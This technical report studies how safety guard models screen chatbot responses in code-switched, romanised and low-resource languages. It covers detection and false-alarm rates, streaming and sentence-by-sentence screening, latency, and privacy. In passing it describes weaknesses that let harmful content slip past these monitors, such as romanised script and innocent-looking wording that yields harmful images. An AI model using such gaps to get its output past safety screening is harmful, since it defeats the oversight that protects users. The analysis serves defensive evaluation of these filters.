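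Some of the extra flags on mixed text were clearly mistakes. One prompt asking for a picture of a man holding "igiya" was flagged as unsafe until Google Translate replaced the Hausa word with "rope". Nobody labelled whether the wording of the prompts was harmful, so the test measures how often the verdicts before and after translation agree, not whether they are correct. Many of the prompts were probably harmless as text, because the organizers had steered the students towards innocent-looking wording that led to harmful images.

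### Hindi in Latin letters

The five-system test by Sabadin and colleagues uses human labels and includes Hindi only in romanised form. On these Hindi sentences, all three guard models had an AUC of 0.54, close to chance, while native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92. The table shows both kinds of error.

| System | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
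| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 72.1% | 22.7% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 40.0% | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| Toxicity classifier | 18.6% | 57.7% | 0.64 |

Each guard flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language because it recognised less of the Hindi, so the low false-alarm rate does not show that Hindi speakers were treated better. The list of offensive words has its Hindi entries in Devanagari, so it matched none of the romanised sentences. It therefore raised no false alarms but missed every hateful sentence.

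The toxicity classifier's higher AUC shows that the difficulty varies by system. The test has no Devanagari version of the sentences, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the Latin letters.

### From prompts to responses

All of these tests used prompts or short sentences. A guard that fails on romanised Hindi in prompts will probably fail on it in responses too, so a very low score is a good reason not to rely on that guard. A high score is weaker evidence that a guard will work on responses, which can be harder to classify even without mixed text. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Indian languages, reports an overall F1 of 82% on prompts and 78% on responses, and PolyGuard's drop was larger.

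Models also mix languages differently from people. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators observed that casual Hindi-English writing is mostly in Latin letters, whereas many of the models' mixed texts included Devanagari. This could make responses easier to screen than prompts, because the script alone identifies the Hindi parts. The annotators also found that models often wrote stiff, bookish Bengali, which a translator may handle better than slang. But a user can remove these advantages by asking the chatbot to answer in Latin letters or copy a casual style.

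A model may also answer a mixed prompt in one language. Gupta and colleagues describe models that unexpectedly fall back on English when the input is mixed. The failure rates for mixed prompts therefore don't measure how many mixed responses a screen will face. An operator can estimate this by running span-level language identification on a sample of the chatbot's answers.

Responses are longer than most of the test prompts, and a harmful passage may take up only a small part of one. The closest tests, which put harmless text around a request, suggest that some guards miss harm in a long mixed answer that they would catch in the passage alone, but these tests don't measure the detection rate for real responses.

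### Identifying and translating spans

The first step in handling a mixed response is to label the language of each word or short run of words, instead of the whole response. When the languages use different scripts, the software can identify them mostly from the letters. When everything is in Latin letters, it also has to use the neighbouring words. A tool that labels 95% of words correctly, with independent errors, will still mislabel at least one word in 64% of 20-word sentences (1 − 0.95²⁰). A practical system therefore starts a new span only when several words in a row have the same new label.

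Gupta and colleagues report that prompted language models often do worse at this task than smaller models trained for it. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a shared task on language identification in code-switched text. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark of romanised instructions mixed with English, cites a resource for identifying 22 Indian languages in both native and Latin script. Comparable resources for romanised Amharic or for Hausa mixed with English would be more useful to many of the operators discussed here.

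Once the system has identified the language of each span, it can translate each one from the right language. It should also translate the complete response as one text, because separate translations lose meaning that depends on several spans. The guard scores both versions, and the pipeline keeps the higher score. X-Guard's method of translating passages one at a time suits a response made of separate paragraphs in different languages. When the language switches within a sentence, translating the whole response matters more, and a general language model may translate it better because it doesn't need a single source-language label.

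Transliterating romanised spans into the native script before translation helps a translator that learned Hindi from Devanagari text. English words in the same sentence should stay as they are, so the romanised spans have to be identified first. Variable spelling causes errors here too, and a wrong transliteration can produce a different real word.

Gupta and colleagues recommend the opposite conversion for language models. They advise writing non-Latin text in Latin letters in a prompt, because the models' vocabulary is mostly English, or including both scripts. The two recommendations are compatible because a translator for Devanagari needs Devanagari, while a general model may do better with Latin letters. An operator can test both on a few hundred sentences.

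A guard can also learn the written forms directly. *BanglaShield* trained its classifier jointly on prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in mixtures with other languages, starting from an encoder pretrained on pairs of translated and transliterated texts. Such a guard would be a sensible fallback when a translator fails on romanised Bangla, though developers would have to build one for each language or group of languages.

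### What closer review costs bilingual users

Failed language identification shows only that the pipeline's verdict is uncertain, which is a reason to review the response more closely rather than refuse it. Suppose a service produces a million responses a day and can't identify the language of 100,000 of them. If one in 1,000 of these is harmful, ten times the rate assumed in the earlier examples, refusing them all would stop 100 harmful responses and 99,900 harmless ones.

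Reviewing all 100,000 responses by hand would take about 1,670 hours a day at one minute each. If extra automatic checks, such as a second translation and a multilingual guard, cleared 95% of them, reviewers would have 5,000 left, or about 83 hours of work. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. For mixed text, reviewers need to know both languages and how people combine them.

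The extra checks also flag more harmless responses. Suppose the guard scores three translations of each mixed response: one of the whole text, one done span by span, and one made after converting the text to the native script. If each version wrongly triggers a flag for 4% of harmless responses and the errors are independent, the pipeline flags 11.5% of them (1 − 0.96³). Someone who gets 20 harmless mixed answers a week would lose about two, compared with fewer than one for a user who writes in a single language. The real rate will be lower because the three versions share many errors, but it can't fall below 4% unless the operator raises the thresholds.

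False alarms on mixed-language text may lead users to write only in English, which excludes people whose English is weak. To judge whether the false alarms are acceptable, bilingual speakers can collect harmless mixed responses from the service and rewrite each in one language. The difference between the false-alarm rates on the two versions is the extra burden on people who mix languages. Gupta and colleagues advise making this comparison and reporting results separately by script and by how often the language changes. A filter could work well on English with a few Hindi words but block most answers in romanised Hindi, and a single average could hide this difference.

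## Delay, computing cost and streamed responses

Most chat services stream their answers, showing text as the model writes it, so users notice any delay from translation or screening. An operator can hold text back until a guard clears it, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the guard flags it. Holding back the whole answer removes the advantage of streaming. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that if the service shows text immediately, a user may see the harmful part before the guard flags it.

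### A 600-token answer

Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer in Hausa at 60 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second. Suppose also that a translator writes an English version of the same length at 200 tokens per second, and an English guard classifies it in 0.2 seconds. Writing the answer takes 10 seconds and translating it takes 3, so if the operator holds the answer back until the guard has classified it, the user sees nothing for 13.2 seconds.

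An English speaker whose answer went through the same guard would wait 10.2 seconds, so most of the delay comes from holding back the answer until it is complete. Screening sentence by sentence avoids this. The model writes a 30-token sentence in 0.5 seconds, the translator takes 0.15 seconds and the guard 0.1 seconds, so the first sentence appears after 0.75 seconds. Translation and classification together take half as long as writing the next sentence, so screening keeps pace with the model and the last of the 20 sentences appears after 10.25 seconds.

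Screening falls behind the model when the translator is busy. If other users' requests slow the translator to 50 tokens per second, it needs 0.6 seconds per sentence. A machine that translates and classifies the sentences one at a time then spends 0.7 seconds on each, and the last sentence appears after 14.5 seconds, 4.5 seconds after the model finished writing.

Checking a streamed response after every sentence also increases the guard's computation. The guard needs the whole translation so far to recognize harm that is spread over several sentences. If it starts afresh each time, it processes 30 tokens, then 60, and so on up to 600, for a total of 6,300 tokens instead of 600. A guard designed for streaming can keep its earlier computations and process only the new tokens.

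### What sentence-by-sentence translation loses

Thirty tokens may not contain a whole sentence. In languages that put the verb late in the sentence, such as Amharic or Hindi, a translator given only the first half may receive "the money from her account" without the verb that shows whether the advice is to take it or protect it. Waiting for the end of the sentence solves this, but the model takes 1.5 seconds to write a 90-token sentence.

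Even a complete sentence can be ambiguous on its own. In Swahili, the same verb prefix can mean "he" or "she". If an answer gives a relative's PIN in one sentence and says "enter it while she is asleep" two sentences later, a translator that sees only the later sentence might write "put it in while he is asleep", which sounds harmless. The operator can give the translator the preceding sentences as context and ask it to translate only the newest one. This adds little delay, because models process input much faster than they write output.

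Even with the full translation so far, a guard may recognize a dangerous recipe only at the fourth step, when the first three are already on the user's screen. The operator can reduce this risk by showing each sentence only after the guard has cleared the next two. In the example, the first sentence would then appear after 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75.

### Guards for unfinished answers

*HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If a guard stops the answer there, it will interrupt chemistry students, but if it waits, it may let the procedure through. *FreoStream* (2026) also describes how streaming guards, which lack the later text, tend to stop harmless answers on sensitive topics and to miss some harm when users try to trick the model. It trains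 a guard to reason about what may come next, while the guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations are.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that guards trained on complete answers do worse on incomplete ones. They built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with detailed labels so that a guard could learn from partial text.

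Some guards score every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that labels each token safe, unsafe or possibly controversial as the main model writes it. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, to find where each unsafe training answer became harmful, Qwen3Guard's developers had a model continue the answer from every point and looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe. A language model then checked the result.

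A guard that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, independently of the others, and stops at the first flag, it will stop 5.8% of harmless 600-token answers (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰). Qwen3Guard therefore requires two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when one token has a harm score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70, so that it can also catch very short harmful answers.

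HaloGuard's developers also found that their guard had learned to judge the prompt instead of the answer. In their original training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without considering how an answer developed. When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The developers then trained it further on 106,043 answers, including 27,280 that turned harmful partway through, and averaged the old and new versions. The average F1 on six English test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%.

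These additional answers are all in English. The 17-language version learned from PolyGuard's data instead, so it may still rely too much on the prompt and block harmless refusals.

Scoring individual tokens is less useful for a pipeline that translates first, because the translator usually needs most of a sentence to produce reliable English. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that classifies one sentence at a time while the main model continues writing, which fits translation better. It reportedly detects 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.41%. That rate is about twice the 3.7% assumed earlier for the translating pipeline, so earlier detection may interrupt more answers.

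### More tokens for the same answer

Speakers of many low-resource languages wait longer even without screening, because their text takes more tokens. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary from strings that are common in its training text, which is mostly in English and a few other languages. A common English word is often one token, while a Hausa word of the same length may take three or four. The script can add more tokens. Computers usually store an unaccented Latin letter as one byte and an Amharic character as three, so a tokeniser that splits unfamiliar text into single bytes can turn a five-character Amharic word into 15 tokens.

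Bansal and Mishra found that their guard was less reliable in Icelandic than in some other languages written in Latin letters. They attribute this to the tokeniser splitting Icelandic's many word forms into fragments. The guard accepts at most 512 tokens, so they discarded longer texts from their data. This removed up to 3% of the texts in a few languages and more in languages with heavy fragmentation.

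Suppose the 600-token English answer takes 1,200 tokens in Amharic, which the main model needs 20 seconds to write. Translation still takes 3 seconds because the translator still writes about 600 English tokens. If the operator screens complete answers, the Amharic speaker waits 23.2 seconds. A guard with a 512-token limit would have to process the Amharic answer in three pieces, compared with two for the English translation.

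### Measured speeds

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) compared their small encoder guards with larger guards that write out a verdict. The table shows the median time to classify one text and the number of texts classified per second.

| Guard | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Texts per second at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge (English) | 6.5 ms | 9.3 ms | 499 |
| Opir-edge-multilang | 13.0 ms | 15.6 ms | 307 |
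| Opir-multitask-multilang | 10.9 ms | 13.3 ms | 124 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 69.8 ms | 71.8 ms | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.5 ms | 91.3 ms | 65 |
| WildGuard | 242.6 ms | 243.0 ms | 29 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 309.4 ms | 308.6 ms | 24 |

The benchmark log does not record the hardware, so the figures are useful only for comparing these guards with one another. The authors say that all their models are at least ten times faster than Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter guard, which took 97.6 milliseconds at 1,024 tokens. Their own figures support this only for Opir-edge, and the slowest Opir model, at 25.7 milliseconds, is less than four times faster.

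The larger guards take almost as long to check 64 tokens as 1,024, probably because they spend most of the time writing the verdict. Checking an answer sentence by sentence therefore takes them nearly 20 times as long in total as checking it once. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard takes close to the 0.1 seconds assumed in the example. The larger PolyGuard would bring the total to 0.46 seconds per sentence, which is barely fast enough to keep up with the main model.

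Guards that explain their verdicts are even slower. If X-Guard writes a 100-token assessment at 200 tokens per second, each verdict takes 0.5 seconds, and with translation added, the guard cannot keep up with the example's model. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that X-Guard needs substantial computing resources, which could limit its use.

The fast encoders are most useful after translation. The multilingual Opir models cover 23 languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa, and their non-English training text is machine-translated. Opir-edge-multilang's F1, averaged over safe and unsafe texts, was 0.92 on English responses from WildGuardMix and 0.69 on PolyGuard's responses, though its training data included part of WildGuardMix. Bansal and Mishra report that their encoder guard is more than ten times faster than large guards, but they publish no timings.

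An operator can avoid most of a guard's computation by reusing the main model's activations, as OmniGuard does. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured the time to classify the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, on one Nvidia L40 graphics processor. OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds, DuoGuard took 4.85, Llama Guard 3 took 87.25 and PolyGuard took 409.90. If these times cover all 520 requests, PolyGuard needed about 0.8 seconds per request, more than twice as long as in the Opir test, so timings from different machines are hard to compare.

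OmniGuard's figure excludes the main model's computation, which is needed to process the prompt anyway. *Kelp* (2025) describes a small module that detects harm while the main model writes a response, using activations the model already computes. Neither method needs a translation, but Verma and colleagues warn that OmniGuard may fail in a language the main model does not understand.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that screening takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one Nvidia H100 processor screens 64 responses at once. If this is the delay added to each response, users will not notice it, because a model that writes 60 tokens per second takes about 17 milliseconds per token. If it is each response's share of the processor's time, screening one token from each of the 64 responses takes about 24 milliseconds, and the guard will fall behind the model unless it processes several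 tokens from each response together.

Translation will probably take more computing time than classification. At 3 seconds per answer, a translator that handles one answer at a time needs 833 hours for a million answers. If it could handle 32 at once without slowing down, it would need 26 hours. At the speeds in the table, the larger PolyGuard would classify a million 1,024-token texts in about 12 hours, and Opir-edge-multilang would do so in less than one hour.

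### Translating less often

The operator can limit the delay by translating fewer answers or by translating them when nobody is waiting. The next table applies the assumed speeds to each arrangement, on the assumption that a direct guard also needs 0.1 seconds per sentence.

| Arrangement | First sentence appears after | Answers translated |
|---|---|---|
| Translate every answer, sentence by sentence | 0.75 s | All |
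| Translate only languages where direct classification is weak | 0.75 s in those languages, 0.6 s in others | All in those languages |
| Translate only when the direct guard is unsure | 0.6 s, or 0.85 s if translated | A chosen share |
| Run both paths at once and wait for both | 0.75 s | All |
| Check after delivery | Almost immediately | All or a sample |

Deciding by language whether to translate is simple to run but requires comparing both methods in each language. An operator choosing between X-Guard and Llama Guard 3, for example, would translate Hindi and classify French directly. Without labelled responses in Hausa or Twi, the operator has to guess which method works better in those languages.

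Translating only doubtful cases reduces the number of translations further. Suppose a million responses in one language include 100 harmful ones. The direct guard flags 50 of these with high confidence, passes 20 with high confidence, so that they are never translated, and gives the other 30 borderline scores. It also gives borderline scores to 100,000 harmless responses. If translating the borderline responses and then classifying them catches 82% of the harmful ones, the system catches about 75 harmful responses in total and translates about a tenth of all responses. Translating every response would catch 82 at the same rate.

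This arrangement depends on the direct guard's scores being informative. The guards did little better than chance on romanised Hindi, so their scores would hardly help identify doubtful responses. The operator would do better to translate every response in romanised Hindi.

Running both paths at once uses the most computing and adds false alarms, because a sentence is flagged if either path flags it. It also allows a compromise on delay, in which the service shows each sentence when the direct guard clears it, after 0.6 seconds, and stops the answer if the translating path flags it 0.15 seconds later. When the translator is busy, the flag arrives later and the user has more time to read the harmful sentence.

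Checking an answer after delivery removes the delay. In the example, the verdict arrives after 13.2 seconds, when someone who reads 240 words a minute would have read about 50 words. Withdrawing the rest at that point still protects a person who came across harmful advice by accident, but it does little against a user who wanted the instructions and has already copied them. Because nobody is waiting for the verdict, the operator can use a slower and better translator, run it when demand is low, and look for accounts that repeatedly obtain harmful answers.

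### Who waits

The delay falls on speakers of the languages that the operator translates. If the service holds back each answer until all of it has been screened, the Hausa speaker in the example waits 3 seconds longer than an English speaker, and the Amharic speaker waits 13 seconds longer. If the translator has spare capacity, sentence-by-sentence screening reduces the difference for Hausa to 0.15 seconds, which few people would notice. Translating only doubtful cases still delays speakers of some languages more than others, since guards tend to be least certain in the languages they classify least accurately.

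An average can hide long waits for a small share of users. If 2% of users wait 23.2 seconds and the rest wait 0.6, the average is about one second. An operator should therefore measure the delay separately for each language, including at the busiest hours, and reserve enough translation capacity for the languages that depend on it.

### Sending responses to an outside translator

An operator can avoid running a translator by sending each response to a commercial translation service. The service then receives text that may mention the user's illness, debts or family, and receives more if the pipeline also translates the prompt. At the rates assumed earlier, 999,900 of every million responses sent would be harmless. The operator would share Hausa speakers' conversations with another company but not English speakers'.

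A contract can forbid the company to store the text or train models on it, and the EU's data protection law requires a contract when one company processes personal data on another's behalf. The operator can also remove names and account numbers before sending a response, but the software that finds them may work poorly in a low-resource language. Removing too much can also hide the harm, for example by deleting the name of a person the response helps to harass.

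Running an open translation model on the operator's own machines, as in the X-Guard pipeline, avoids sending text to an outside company, but it takes more computing and may produce worse translations in some languages. Bansal and Mishra propose small guards that run on the user's phone or laptop, which would avoid both the outside company and the network delay. A user who controls the device could switch such a guard off, so it would protect people from unwanted answers better than it would stop deliberate misuse.
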